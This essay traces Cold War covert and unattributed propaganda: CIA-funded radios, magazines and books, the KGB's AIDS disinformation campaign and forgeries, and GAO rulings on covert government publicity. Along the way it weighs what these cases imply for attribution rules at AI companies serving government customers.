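The committee said that information and propaganda should "only be attributed to the United States when such attribution is an asset", and that a much larger share of the programme should be unattributed. It explained that audiences often did not believe information from any foreigner and took offence at foreign advice, and that American boasting about material success made them envious.

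Leaving off the label was one way to do this. The committee also wanted local employees to replace many of the Americans who prepared and handed out material, and it wanted the government to make far more use of American companies, universities, missionaries and trade unions already working abroad. It expected the gain in circulation and credibility to outweigh the loss of some control over content.

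These are arguments about what works. The committee insisted that propaganda had to be truthful to be effective, but it thought the United States should put its name on material or leave it off as the local situation required. It saw foreigners' wariness of American claims as an obstacle and recommended ways around it, whereas a signing rule protects their ability to make that judgement.

An agreement of November 1951 determined which agency could run an unsigned project. The CIA alone handled any project whose exposure would gravely embarrass the US government, discredit the work itself or badly hurt the newspaper, station or publisher that carried it. If officials in the field disagreed about how bad exposure would be, they referred the case to Washington. Other agencies could run any project below that threshold, signed or not.

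The committee found that agencies had frequently ignored the agreement, sometimes with serious consequences, and that several of them had unknowingly supported the same local organisation. The committee wanted the American ambassador in each country to coordinate all unattributed propaganda.

### Unsigned work by the open agencies

The State Department's information service, which USIA took over in August 1953, was already producing unsigned material. The Voice of America placed programmes on local stations abroad, some without attribution, and the service had paid for what the committee called "a few excellent unattributed films". The committee wanted government films to be unattributed wherever possible and made by local studios. It also said that unattributed American programmes could fill airtime on the new television networks in other countries. The Mutual Security Agency, which ran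 American aid to Europe, had gone further and published material covertly. The committee thought that this did not suit an aid agency and belonged with the CIA.

The book programme was larger. The government subsidised translations and had a $10 million revolving fund to guarantee publishers against losses in countries that restricted foreign exchange. The committee wanted the government to help distribute even books that contained justified criticism of American life. USIA continued to subsidise books, and in 1966 its director, Leonard Marks, told a congressional hearing that telling readers about the government's role would reduce the books' value.

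The committee's figures give only a rough idea of the scale. For 1953 it put spending on propaganda in the non-communist world at $120 million for the State Department and $50 million for the Mutual Security Agency. It left the CIA's and the Pentagon's figures out of every copy but the president's. But it also wrote that the $140 million spent in Western Europe was two-thirds of the total. That implies a total of about $210 million, which leaves about $40 million for the CIA and the Pentagon together. The two open agencies therefore spent around four-fifths of the money. Even a modest unsigned share of their output could have rivalled the CIA's spending on covert propaganda, though the figures do not separate signed work from unsigned.

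If USIA had been an AI company's customer, it would have passed any identity check, and the company could not have told from the agency's requests for articles, film scripts and translations which ones would be released unsigned. USIA operated openly, but that guaranteed very little about whether its material would be attributed, so the company would have needed the agency to promise to sign each campaign.

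### Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty

The two grey radio stations come closest to a test of what happens when a government admits its role. The Wilson Center's *Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty*, an annotated collection of declassified documents, traces the idea to 1948, when the diplomat George Kennan proposed that a committee of private citizens, working closely with the government, sponsor refugees from the East. This led to the National Committee for a Free Europe, which a 1949 agreement with the government's covert action office described as "autonomous" but "with due regard for the source of its funds". Radio Free Europe began broadcasting to the Soviet satellites in 1950, and Radio Liberation began broadcasting in Russian from Munich in March 1953.

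The stations' private status was useful. According to the Cold War Radio Museum, the Crusade for Freedom, the public fundraising campaign, boasted in a 1951 leaflet that Radio Free Europe, unlike the Voice of America, was "not restricted by the ethics of diplomacy".

The US government's connection to Radio Free Europe was a poorly kept secret. By 1953 the Jackson Committee was discussing a suggestion that the government admit the connection, because the cover had "worn thin". The committee recommended studying whether other countries could act as sponsors to provide better cover. In 1955 the British Foreign Office asked the Treasury to let the station import equipment duty-free, explaining in its letter that the money was American, "contributed covertly", and that Washington could not admit it. In 1959 Poland's communist leader, Władysław Gomułka, complained to Vice President Nixon about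 the station's abuse.

Listeners in Warsaw could make the same guess. The Americans who gave money to the Crusade for Freedom and its successor, believing that private donors kept the stations running, had the best claim to have been misled. The newspaper editorial *Radio Free Europe's Cost* reported Senator Clifford Case's 1971 statement that the appeals had used free advertising worth between $12 million and $20 million in the previous year and had apparently raised less than $100,000.

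Hidden sponsorship also made the stations harder to supervise. After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, critics accused Radio Free Europe of encouraging the rebels to expect Western help. A CIA official told the agency's director that the station's broadcasts had not incited revolution or promised military intervention, but the CIA was judging its own project. CIA officers noted that the committee in New York had not passed on some of their policy guidance to the station in Munich. In January 1957 the State Department called for a fundamental change in both stations' broadcasts, and CIA officials resisted.

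In February 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the National Student Association, the main American student federation, and the press then began to look at the radios too. President Johnson accepted a recommendation that no federal agency should covertly finance American educational or private voluntary organisations. That September the Radio Study Group (1967), an official working party, advised that the CIA keep funding the stations but that the US government acknowledge its support.

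To buy time, the government gave the stations lump sums totalling $49 million in December 1967, according to *Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty*, a volume of State Department documents. The payment allowed the CIA to stop funding them by the official deadline and left open the option of resuming later. In February 1969 Henry Kissinger told President Nixon that the ban did not apply to the stations because they were not "private voluntary organizations", although the government had presented them to the public as such for nearly twenty years. The same volume lists a paper prepared that month for Nixon's press secretary, in case the story broke during a trip to Europe.

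Senator Case disclosed in the Senate in January 1971 that the CIA funded Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty. CIA funding ended on 30 June, after the agency had warned the stations to prepare to close, and Congress voted temporary money at the last minute. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. radio in Europe* reported that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved $35 million of open support in July. But the CIA supervised the stations until 30 March 1972. During those nine months, a notice saying that Congress paid for the broadcasts would have been true but would have omitted the CIA's continuing supervision. Congress then put the stations under a new Board for International Broadcasting, and the GAO, Congress's auditing office, later examined the board's oversight.

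The best figures on whether the audience left are for Poland. The Cold War Radio Museum, whose site defends the stations, takes them from R. Eugene Parta, who ran the stations' audience research.

| | Radio Free Europe, weekly reach in Poland | Voice of America, weekly reach in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 50% | slightly over 10% |
| 1971, during strikes and protests | 80% | 20% |
| Later 1970s, typical range | 40–50% | 10–20% |

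Radio Free Europe's audience in Poland did not collapse after Congress began openly paying for the station. The jump in 1971 reflects the unrest, when people wanted news from any source, and the small fall afterwards could have many causes. The comparison with the Voice of America is more informative. Radio Free Europe still had several times the audience when Congress was openly paying for both stations, so its lead in the 1960s probably owed little to hiding its sponsor. It offered Poles news about Poland in their own language from Polish exiles, which the Voice of America did much less.

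These numbers are uncertain because researchers could not poll freely in communist Poland and relied on Poles travelling in the West. The 1969 figure also comes after the first press reports about the CIA, so it is not a clean baseline. Radio Liberty has no baseline. The Hoover Institution describes research on Soviet listeners as essentially anecdotal until 1970. According to the first rough projections, from about 2,000 interviews in 1970–72, the Voice of America, an openly American station, had the largest audience in the Soviet Union.

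Audience size also does not measure trust. The Cold War Radio Museum maintains that East Europeans did not much care where the money came from, and that the founders later admitted the secrecy had been a mistake. The first claim is plausible, if only because communist newspapers had been calling the stations American for two decades. For the same reason, the case shows little about how a public reacts when it learns of a sponsor it never suspected. It does show that the government could have acknowledged sponsoring these broadcasts years earlier without losing many listeners, and that officials kept the secret mainly to avoid embarrassment at home and in West Germany, the host country.

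### Sponsors that the participants did not know about

In the radio case the managers knew who was paying, but the Congress for Cultural Freedom, founded in Berlin in 1950, hid its CIA funding even from many of the people who did its work. Its organiser, Michael Josselson, worked for the CIA. The Congress organised conferences and paid for magazines to win intellectuals away from communism. The best known of the magazines was the London monthly *Encounter*. Radio Free's *Fragments of Sol Chaneles' Lost Manuscript on CIA Book Publishing Operations* (2020), a reprint that is weak evidence by itself, also names *Transition* in Africa and *Mundo Nuevo* in Latin America.

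A declassified CIA history in the National Archives credits much of the success to Josselson's judgement. He used prominent Americans as spokesmen without their consent. He also had to spend CIA money on criticism of American policy, because European intellectuals would not have trusted a magazine that never disagreed with Washington.

The CIA's historian concluded that writers such as Raymond Aron, Arthur Schlesinger and Stephen Spender had lost none of their reputation for independence. Spender and his fellow editor Frank Kermode nevertheless resigned from *Encounter* in 1967, when the funding became public. Even if the writers' reputations survived, the CIA may still have wronged the contributors, whose names it used for a government project without asking them, or the readers, who thought they were following a debate among independent writers.

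Senator Frank Church's committee, which investigated the U.S. intelligence agencies and reported in 1976, found the same pattern in the National Student Association. The CIA paid for the association's international work from 1952 to 1967. Each year only the association's president and its vice president for international affairs knew, and they signed a secrecy agreement. The CIA maintained that the students spoke for themselves, and the committee largely accepted that this had been the aim. It also found that the agency had used summer seminars to spot and promote future leaders, and had sponsored more than 250 students to attend youth festivals, where it used them for tasks such as reporting on Soviet security.

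The CIA passed the money through foundations. The committee examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 made between 1963 and 1966 by 164 American foundations, excluding Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. At least 108 of the grants involved CIA funds, including nearly half of those for international activities. An internal CIA study from 1966 recommended using real foundations rather than invented ones, because democratic organisations needed to assure "their own unwitting members" that their income was respectable and private.

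Asking customers to name their sponsor would often have failed in these cases. An unwitting editor or student delegate would have honestly told an AI company that no government was involved, and the company would have needed other evidence, usually about funding, to learn otherwise.

### Books, and stories that came home

The Church Committee reported that the CIA had produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books by the end of 1967, about a quarter of them in English. More often than not, the author did not know about the subsidy. The agency's head of covert action wrote in 1961 that books were the most important weapon of long-range propaganda. One advantage of handling them secretly, he wrote, was that the agency could publish work that should not be "contaminated" by an open link to the government. When the agency dealt with an author directly, he wanted officers to check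 the manuscript at every stage and use payment to enforce control.

Some of the output was deceptive by any definition. The CIA had its own people prepare *The Penkovskiy Papers* (1965), which drew on real case files about a Soviet officer who had spied for the West, and sold the rights through a trust fund to a publisher who did not know of the government's interest. But the list for 1967, which runs to well over 200 titles, also has books on wildlife and safaris, Machiavelli's *The Prince* in Swahili and T. S. Eliot in Russian. A rule against concealment would forbid Eliot's poems along with the rest, though nobody could object to their accuracy. A government that merely wanted Russians to read Eliot would have had no obvious need to hide its role, which makes the rule less harsh than it seems.

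These books and articles did not stay abroad. Officials called what came back "fallout", and Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, told his officers in 1967 that it was "inevitable and consequently permissible". He did forbid the agency to publish books, magazines or newspapers inside the United States. The Church Committee found several ways around that barrier, not all of them intended:

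- The CIA owned two news services in Europe, and more than 30 American newspapers subscribed to the larger one. The agency told a senior figure at the major dailies who controlled the services, but readers had no such notice.
- During the propaganda effort against Salvador Allende in Chile in September 1970, a CIA cable summary noted with satisfaction that newspapers in seven Latin American cities were repeating its themes, and that items had also appeared in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.
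- CIA records from 1967 describe some of its books on China as circulating mainly in the United States before distribution abroad. At least once, a CIA writer under contract reviewed an agency book for the *New York Times*.
- In 1974 and 1975 the CIA gave $170,000 a year for the publications of a Vietnamese institution, and the Vietnamese embassy sent its magazine to every member of Congress.

The committee accepted that the CIA had not set out to influence Congress over Vietnam. The agency had started the institution for other purposes and lost track of where its material went. The CIA recognised the danger in one narrow case, requiring its officers to warn the State Department and other agencies when a black propaganda operation might mislead senior American officials. It had no such procedure to protect Congress or the public.

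In February 1976, the CIA promised to stop paying accredited correspondents. At the time, it had covert relationships with about 50 American journalists or employees of American media, and the new rule covered fewer than half of them. The Church Committee thought a free press was the best defence against anyone's propaganda and wanted American reporters left alone, but it didn't ask for an end to covert propaganda abroad.

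### A border instead of a signature

Congress had dealt with propaganda at home through the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, the legal basis for the open information programme. The act aimed the programme at foreigners and restricted its circulation in the United States, so Americans could see little of what their government was telling the world. The Jackson Committee blamed the act in part for the public's confusion about the programme, and supported letting officials release information about it at home without waiting for a request. Congress instead tightened the restriction in 1972, and in 1985 it barred USIA from distributing its programme material in the United States at all.

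The law made some sense, because a government that propagandises its own voters can entrench itself. But it applied to the USIA and not to the CIA. By the 1970s, therefore, an American could not ordinarily get an attributed USIA film about Chile, but could read an unattributed CIA item on the same subject in a newspaper.

The Smith-Mundt Modernization Act, which took effect in July 2013, relaxed the ban. The State Department, which had absorbed most of USIA in 1999, and the government's foreign broadcasters may now make their material available in the United States on request. They still may not use their funds to influence American opinion. By then the old restriction had little effect online, where Americans could read Voice of America reports as easily as foreign audiences could.

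The fallout cases are evidence against a similar rule for AI companies, under which governments could persuade foreigners but not their own citizens. The CIA had a strict order against publishing at home, and its officers mostly meant to obey it, but its material still reached American newspapers and Congress. When a foreign newspaper picked up a signed USIA article, a careful editor could at least name the source, which was not possible with the CIA's unsigned material.

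## The Soviet record: the KGB and the passage from hidden to open channels

Attribution protected readers less well in the Soviet case than in the American one, because the Soviet Union's open agencies regularly carried stories that the KGB had planted abroad. An editor who credited such a story to TASS, the Soviet state news agency, would have named the source correctly but still misled readers about where the story began.

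The KGB, the Soviet security service, called its influence work active measures. Specialists differ on how much of it was secret. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, told the US Senate in March 2017 that active measures almost always conceal or falsify their source. At the same hearing Roy Godson (2017), a scholar of intelligence, described them as a centrally directed mix of overt and covert techniques, of which forgery was only one. The State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) treats deception as central to active measures and secrecy as common but not essential. The best-documented Soviet campaign, a story that the Pentagon had created AIDS, is closer to Godson's description. It began anonymously and spread around the world only after openly Soviet outlets took it up.

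### The machinery

According to William Casey, Reagan's first CIA director, three bodies in Moscow ran active measures and coordinated them in joint campaigns. The KGB's Service A did the covert work, including forgeries. It began as a department in 1959 and became a service, headed by a general, in 1971. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) puts the disinformation staff at about 700 officers. The International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee ran the front organisations and dealt with communist parties abroad, and the party's International Information Department directed media campaigns.

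Sorted by colour, the main channels looked like this to their audiences:

| Channel | What its audience could see | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| TASS, Radio Moscow and the Novosti press agency | A Soviet outlet under its own name | White |
| The World Peace Council and similar fronts | An independent campaign for a good cause | Grey |
| Foreign newspapers friendly to Moscow | A local newspaper | Grey, or black when the KGB invented the author |
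| Service A | Nothing, since its work appeared under other names | Black |

A 1988 USIA report used the same colours, listing KGB operations as black and the International Department's as grey. It reserved white for TASS, Novosti, Radio Moscow and the embassy press offices when they repeated the same themes. The Czechoslovak state news agency summarised the report, and the country's communist intelligence service filed the summary, which minulost.cz's *Active Measures in the Era of Glasnost* reproduces.

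That scheme sorts offices by colour, but one office could do work of more than one colour. USIA noted that the white agencies also gave cover to KGB officers. Novosti helped the KGB spread the AIDS story, according to the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. The State Department gave the example of a forgery that accuses the United States of plotting to kill a foreign leader. Novosti might keep repeating the accusation after the Americans had exposed the document. Novosti's readers knew they were reading a Soviet agency, but not that it was repeating a forger's accusation.

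Fronts could serve as links in the same kind of chain. After the military coup in Fiji in May 1987, Radio Moscow reported a statement by the World Peace Council. The statement, citing a left-wing British newspaper, said that a former deputy director of the CIA had been in Fiji while the plotters were making their plans. Radio Moscow and the Council each named their source truthfully, but listeners had no notice that both answered to the Soviet government. A CIA paper tracks a further TASS story, which blamed the CIA, from Moscow on 1 June to Zimbabwe the next day and Uruguay the day after.

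Many people who came to the fronts' events cared about the stated cause. In 1983 the Council staged a peace assembly in Prague that drew 1,843 organisations from 132 countries. In 1982 Reagan had called supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons "honest and sincere people" whom others were manipulating. But Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said after its hearings that year that Soviet agents had "no significant influence" on the freeze movement. Later in the decade a CIA assessment found that Moscow was dissatisfied with the fronts' performance and was moving towards open dialogue with the West. If that is right, the Soviet leadership had concluded that it did better with Western audiences by speaking in its own name.

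The KGB worked with allied services, above all the East German Ministry for State Security (the Stasi). East German and Czechoslovak officers produced a book called *Who's Who in the CIA* (1968). Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak officer who defected that year, said he had helped write it. He thought only about half the people listed worked for the CIA. In 1970 the Tupamaros, an armed group in Uruguay, killed Daniel Mitrione, an American aid official, and cited his entry in the book as justification. Mitrione had never been a CIA officer. Bittman first testified to the US Senate in 1971.

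### The AIDS story, step by step

In mid-July 1983 the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, printed a letter under the headline "AIDS may invade India". The newspaper described the author as "a well-known American scientist and anthropologist" who wanted to remain anonymous. The letter, which Geissler and Sprinkle quote at length in *Disinformation squared*, mixed true and false statements about American biological weapons research. It concluded that experts at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, had developed the virus, and added that the next experiments would take place in Pakistan.

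A reader in Delhi could tell that the *Patriot* leaned towards Moscow, and might have heard the rumour that the KGB had founded it, but nothing in the paper tied the letter to the Soviet Union. If the KGB wrote the letter, it was black propaganda in the strict sense, because it was attributed to an invented American. Historians generally assume that the KGB wrote it, but they infer this from the paper's reputation and later events. The earliest KGB document Nehring found on the campaign dates from two years after the letter.

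In those two years the story appeared only in minor publications, most of them under KGB control or sympathetic to Moscow. Then, on 7 September 1985, the KGB sent a telegram to Bulgarian State Security asking for help in persuading foreigners that AIDS came from secret American experiments with a biological weapon "that spun out of control". It cited "facts" that newspapers in developing countries, especially India, had already published. If the *Patriot* letter was the KGB's own work, the KGB was citing itself as a source even in a secret message to an ally.

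On 30 October 1985 *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a Moscow cultural weekly, ran an article by Valentin Zapevalov that named the *Patriot* as a source. This was white propaganda, since readers knew the weekly was an official Soviet paper. The article also seemed to offer them an independent Indian source, though the letter was hard to find. When a *Times of India* journalist asked the *Patriot*'s editor for a copy in 1986, the editor offered to search the files but never produced one. London's *Sunday Telegraph* reported that the *Patriot* had never carried the letter, but the American embassy in Delhi did obtain a copy.

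USIA described a standard Soviet method in which officers placed an article in an obscure newspaper in a developing country, a Soviet periodical reprinted it, and Soviet agencies distributed it worldwide. Moscow could then say that it was only repeating the foreign press.

Soviet outlets soon had a British doctor to quote as well. John Seale, a London venereal disease specialist, had written in a medical journal in August 1985 that the virus probably came from an African monkey. In December he said that someone might have made it in a laboratory, and on 26 December Radio Moscow told its English-language listeners that "Dr John Seale of Britain" had concluded as much. Seale later wrote that two articles in the Soviet press, one of them Zapevalov's, had led him to take the idea seriously, so Soviet radio was citing him as foreign confirmation of a claim that Soviet newspapers had helped persuade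 him to make. He was hardly a Soviet agent, since he also suggested that the virus might have come from a Soviet laboratory. In August 1986 the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described in the same journal how Radio Moscow was using Seale, but few of the station's listeners can have read his account.

The pseudo-scientific version came from Jakob Segal, a Soviet citizen and retired biology professor in East Berlin, and his wife Lilli. Segal argued that HIV was made artificially by combining HTLV-I, a human virus, with a sheep virus. In the Segals' account, HIV came from Fort Detrick, and researchers tested it on prisoners, who spread it after their release. In the late summer of 1986, their study circulated in a brochure called "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA" at the Harare summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, the association of states outside the two Cold War blocs.

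The delegates could see that real scientists stood by their own words, but not who had copied the brochure and brought it to Harare, because it gave neither a place nor a year of publication. Researchers had been finding related viruses in African monkeys since 1985, so a virologist could have told the delegates that the study was wrong long before anyone could have identified who had distributed it.

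On 26 October 1986 the *Sunday Express* in London published an interview with Segal. Five days later *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's daily, printed a cartoon about the Pentagon and the AIDS virus, with a caption attributing the claim to "some Western researchers". By April 1987 the story had reached major newspapers in more than 50 countries, according to *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (1987) by Kathleen Bailey, who led the American response at the State Department. The magazine *Out* (2017) names CBS News among the American outlets that passed it on. For all of 1987, Schoen and Lamb count more than 40 appearances in the Soviet-controlled press, and reprints or broadcasts in over 80 countries and 30 languages, though neither their count nor Bailey's measures how many readers believed the story.

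A rule that permitted attributed campaigns would have allowed Zapevalov's article, the Radio Moscow broadcast and the *Pravda* cartoon, because each carried the name of a Soviet outlet. The deception was in an earlier letter, presented as the work of an American who probably did not exist. The KGB's campaign added state names to a story that had started without one, the reverse of the fake Malaysian newspaper, which removed a state's name from material that had once carried it.

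To catch this, a rule has to cover evidence that a state secretly produced and openly cites. An AI company could seldom detect that from one request to translate a TASS article into Swahili. It would have a better chance if the same customer had also requested the anonymous letter. Otherwise it would have to rely on a rule against falsehood, which would have been easier to apply to Segal's study in 1986 than to the *Patriot* letter in 1983, when the origin of AIDS was still an open question.

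### Did the Stasi direct Jakob Segal?

Popular accounts often give the East Germans a large role in the campaign. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *What a Soviet AIDS campaign tells us about disinformation strategies*, for example, states that the Stasi enlisted the Segals. Selvage and Nehring, who are more cautious, show that the Stasi registered an operation called "Denver" in July 1986 and in September promised the Bulgarians a scientific study "proving" that AIDS was an American weapon.

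Wolfgang Mutz, the deputy head of the Stasi's disinformation department, hinted to the Bulgarians that his service had helped to photocopy and distribute the Harare brochure. He also claimed that it had drawn Segal into the research. Another section kept one or both of the Segals on file as "contact persons", a category that did not require them to know they were dealing with the Stasi. Selvage and Nehring do not settle how much the Stasi influenced Segal, because 90% of the files of its foreign intelligence arm disappeared in 1989 and 1990.

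Erhard Geissler, a German molecular biologist, and Robert Hunt Sprinkle, an American physician and policy scholar, had access to the Segals' private papers. They found no Stasi document that mentioned the story before 1986, by which time publications around the world had already described it. People in the West had also been speculating about laboratories without Soviet help, including a Green member of the West German parliament who suggested in January 1985 that someone might have created the virus by accident. Geissler and Sprinkle argue that Segal worked alone, that the Stasi had trouble keeping track of him, and that its officers claimed successes they had not achieved. Their reply to Selvage and Nehring, *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* (2019), calls the Stasi's efforts "late, limited, inept, and inconsequential". They add that a German appeal court found their analysis persuasive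 in a 2017 defamation suit, though that suit concerned a film that Selvage and Nehring had described as partly Stasi-funded, a narrower matter than Segal's independence.

There is good evidence that the Stasi wanted to spread Segal's study, but only weak evidence that it directed him. Mutz's boast to a foreign partner doesn't prove much by itself. If Segal believed his theory, readers were not deceived about the study's author, and only its distributors hid their role. Like the unwitting editors whom the CIA funded, he might honestly have denied working for a government.

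Even the campaign's usual name is doubtful. Günter Bohnsack, a former Stasi officer, said it was "Infektion". Journalists adopted the name, as did a prize-winning article in the CIA's journal. Selvage and Nehring found only "Denver" in the files, and Bohnsack's office had no direct part in the operation.

### A forged White House paper

In February 1980, before the AIDS story began, the CIA testified to the House Intelligence Committee about Soviet forgeries. Seven months later the KGB used one against President Carter, who was running for re-election. It forged a document from the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and an American communist newspaper published it under the headline "Carter's Secret Plan to Keep Black Africans and Black Americans at Odds", evidently to discredit him with both groups. TASS then distributed the newspaper's article, and Soviet embassies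 passed on the TASS version, so in less than a month the forgery had gone from black propaganda, which hides its source, to white propaganda, which is openly attributed.

The White House called a press conference on 17 September to denounce the document as a fake, and the *Washington Post* reported this on page two. Because the spokesman would not say who had made it, the *Post*'s reporter had to guess, and the guesses included Ronald Reagan and other domestic opponents of Carter, who had nothing to do with it.

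The committee returned to the subject in July 1982. It heard from the CIA, the FBI and Stanislav Levchenko, who had run active measures at the KGB's Tokyo office before seeking American asylum in 1979. Levchenko could describe from the inside how the apparatus worked.

### How the Working Group proved its cases

In 1981 the State Department set up the Active Measures Working Group, which included officials from State, the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and USIA. USIA's overseas offices reported suspicious documents and press stories, analysts compared them with known Soviet work, and the group published what it could prove. The State Department distributed 14,000 copies of the group's first report, a four-page document published in October 1981. Members also travelled abroad to show journalists and officials how the forgeries worked.

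Early on, a TASS official picked the group's facts apart at one of its press conferences. After that, its chairman, Dennis Kux, wanted every public accusation to be strong enough to "get a grand jury indictment". The evidence took several forms:

- **Errors in the document.** Forgers sometimes used outdated cable numbers or spelled place names as if from Russian. In July 1983 forged cables from the US embassy in Rome blamed Washington for the attempt on the life of Pope John Paul II. The spelling of "Brasilia" helped to identify them, and the group exposed them in September.
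- **A source inside the KGB.** Before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, African Olympic committees received threatening letters in the name of the Ku Klux Klan. The grammar suggested a Russian speaker but could not settle the matter. An FBI source who had helped to produce the letters then confirmed their origin, though the group had to find a way to say so without exposing him.
- **A trap.** Herbert Romerstein, who ran USIA's office on Soviet disinformation, secretly marked a copy of one of his letters before giving it to a Czechoslovak diplomat. In August 1986 a forgery surfaced in his name, about inflating the Chernobyl death toll, and it carried the mark.

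These cases took weeks or months. The AIDS story took much longer, because the *Patriot* letter had no official letterhead to examine and no named author to question. The group set out the full case in its August 1987 report, four years after the letter.

The Soviet Union was already contradicting itself. In June Viktor Zhdanov, its leading AIDS expert, had told *Pravda* that the disease first appeared in Ghana in 1963, according to a State Department (1987) cable to its embassies. In October Mikhail Gorbachev, holding a marked-up copy of the report, complained angrily about it to Secretary of State George Shultz. Within days Moscow promised to disavow the story, and Soviet scientists did so in the official press in November.

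Gorbachev's reaction is good evidence that the report had some effect. Schoen and Lamb's larger claim that the group's work helped bankrupt the Soviet Union is much harder to believe. USIA later took over the group's leadership, and the last report, *Soviet Active Measures in the 'Post-Cold War' Era 1988-1991*, appeared in 1992. Russian intelligence acknowledged the KGB's part in the AIDS campaign the same year. The KGB's 1985 telegram reached historians through the Bulgarian archives, and one of them, Jordan Baev, cited it in 2009.

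### Whose evidence

Much of this record comes from the Soviet Union's opponents. Levchenko and Bittman were defectors who depended on American protection. Romerstein was a former Stalinist who had spent his career investigating communists. The 1986 and 1987 reports were written because Newt Gingrich, a Republican congressman, had pushed a reporting requirement through Congress. When Reagan said that Moscow had spent about $100 million in Western Europe campaigning against the neutron warhead, he presented a CIA estimate as information. The KGB's claims of success are no more reliable, since officers had reason to impress their superiors and allies.

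Independent checks on the KGB's record are scarce. *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, in The MIT Press Reader, notes that no researcher has ever had access to the archive of KGB foreign intelligence. The CIA's covert propaganda came to light largely through a Senate committee that could demand the agency's files, and nobody has done the same for the KGB's Service A. Service A's successes may therefore look larger than they were, and some of its operations may remain unknown.

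The Working Group judged difficult cases carefully and did not attribute every forgery to the Soviets. In 1983 it denounced a faked recording of Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, and came close to telling a CBS journalist that the Soviets had made it. It held back, and the following January a British rock band, Crass, admitted to the hoax. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Soviets, was a member of the group for a time and briefly led it.

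When the Israelis forged a transcript of the American defence secretary discussing tank sales with Saudi officials, the group prepared a statement for the press. Kux recalled that their superiors told them to "go away and shut up". He thought the government should expose every forgery aimed at the United States, whoever made it. An AI company that banned only the campaigns its own government had publicly named would have missed this forgery.

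## Laws that turn on disclosure, and how they have worked

Since 1951 Congress has included much the same ban in its annual spending laws, forbidding federal agencies to use public money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" that Congress has not authorised. Congress never defined the phrase, so its auditing office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), interprets it case by case, usually when a member of Congress complains. GAO reads the ban narrowly, because agencies also have a duty to tell the public what they are doing. It objects to self-praise, purely partisan material and covert propaganda.

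GAO defines covert propaganda as material that an agency makes or pays for and that its target audience cannot trace to the agency. In 1986 the Small Business Administration sent newspapers ready-made editorials backing President Reagan's plan to merge it into another department. The editors knew who had written them, but their readers would not have known, and GAO found a violation. The following year GAO objected to opinion pieces on Central America that the State Department had paid consultants to write. In that case, the newspapers did not know about the department's role either.

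### Karen Ryan reporting

In early 2004, some 40 television stations broadcast material about a new prescription drug benefit under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The Medicare agency had supplied it as a video news release, a package that public relations firms send to newsrooms. It contained loose footage, fact cards, and finished news reports with an introduction for the station's anchor to read. The English reports ended, "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." Ryan worked for a government subcontractor, and officials had approved her script. A station in Baton Rouge ran one whole report, including the introduction.

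The agency replied that it had labelled the package, so no newsroom could have been deceived. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2004) judged each part of the package by its intended audience. It found the footage and cards lawful because they were for journalists, who knew the source, but found that the finished reports broke the ban because they were for viewers, who did not. Stations could have edited the reports, but the agency had designed them to air unedited. The label had also worked badly in newsrooms, since some stations said they had misread it or taken the report for independent journalism.

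In January 2005 GAO reached the same conclusion about anti-drug reports from the White House drug policy office. According to the office's own records, the reports had reached more than 22 million households on nearly 300 stations. The office argued that they were authorised by Congress's instruction to conduct "news media outreach". GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2005) found that this instruction did not allow the office to act covertly, but that it could keep making news reports if each one told viewers who was behind it.

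GAO does not require a name on every document. The drug office had also sent state prosecutors an open letter against legalising marijuana, with an unsigned attachment. GAO accepted this because the prosecutors received the attachment with the signed letter.

### Speakers who agree with the government

In 2003 Armstrong Williams, a conservative commentator with his own television and radio show, offered the Education Department his help promoting the No Child Left Behind Act, President Bush's school reform law. He would charge less than his usual fee because he believed in the law. The department arranged the work through Ketchum, the public relations firm that had also handled the Medicare campaign. The contract called for overt advertisements, but it also required Ketchum to have Williams "regularly comment" on the law. His company received $186,000 and reported 168 activities besides the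 advertisements. It had told the department that favourable commentaries would amount to "passive endorsements" from the outlets that carried them.

GAO's *Department of Education* (2005) found that the department had engaged in covert propaganda by buying commentary from Armstrong Williams without requiring him to tell his audiences that he was being paid. The sincerity of his views made no difference. The department argued that it had paid only for the advertisements, but GAO rejected this because the contract included the instruction to comment.

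Ten years later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recruited unpaid supporters to promote a rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects. It used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's social media accounts at the same moment. The sign-up page carried the EPA's name and asked people to lend their accounts. On 29 September 2014 the message went out from 980 accounts, and Thunderclap estimated its potential audience at about 1.8 million. It began "Clean water is important to me" and went on to support the EPA's efforts.

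The EPA argued that it had hidden nothing, because the message named the agency and linked to its website. But GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2015) pointed out that a message can mention an agency without revealing that the agency wrote it. Friends who saw the post would have taken it as the supporter's own message about water. GAO treated the 980 supporters as it had treated the television stations, as conduits who knew the source when their audience did not.

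The EPA ran a second campaign around the same time. It offered the public prewritten tweets about the rule, which ended with the handle @EPAWater. GAO accepted the handle as a byline, so it found this campaign lawful, unlike the first.

EPA (2016) rejected the finding in a letter to GAO and congressional leaders. It argued that supporters had adopted the message, because they had to read a description of the campaign, review a draft they could rewrite, and authorise the post themselves. It also cited a 2009 decision in which GAO found no violation when the Pentagon gave talking points, meetings and travel to retired military officers who commented on the wars for television. GAO replied that the Pentagon had not engaged the officers to deliver a particular message, whereas EPA had written the message and looked for people to post it.

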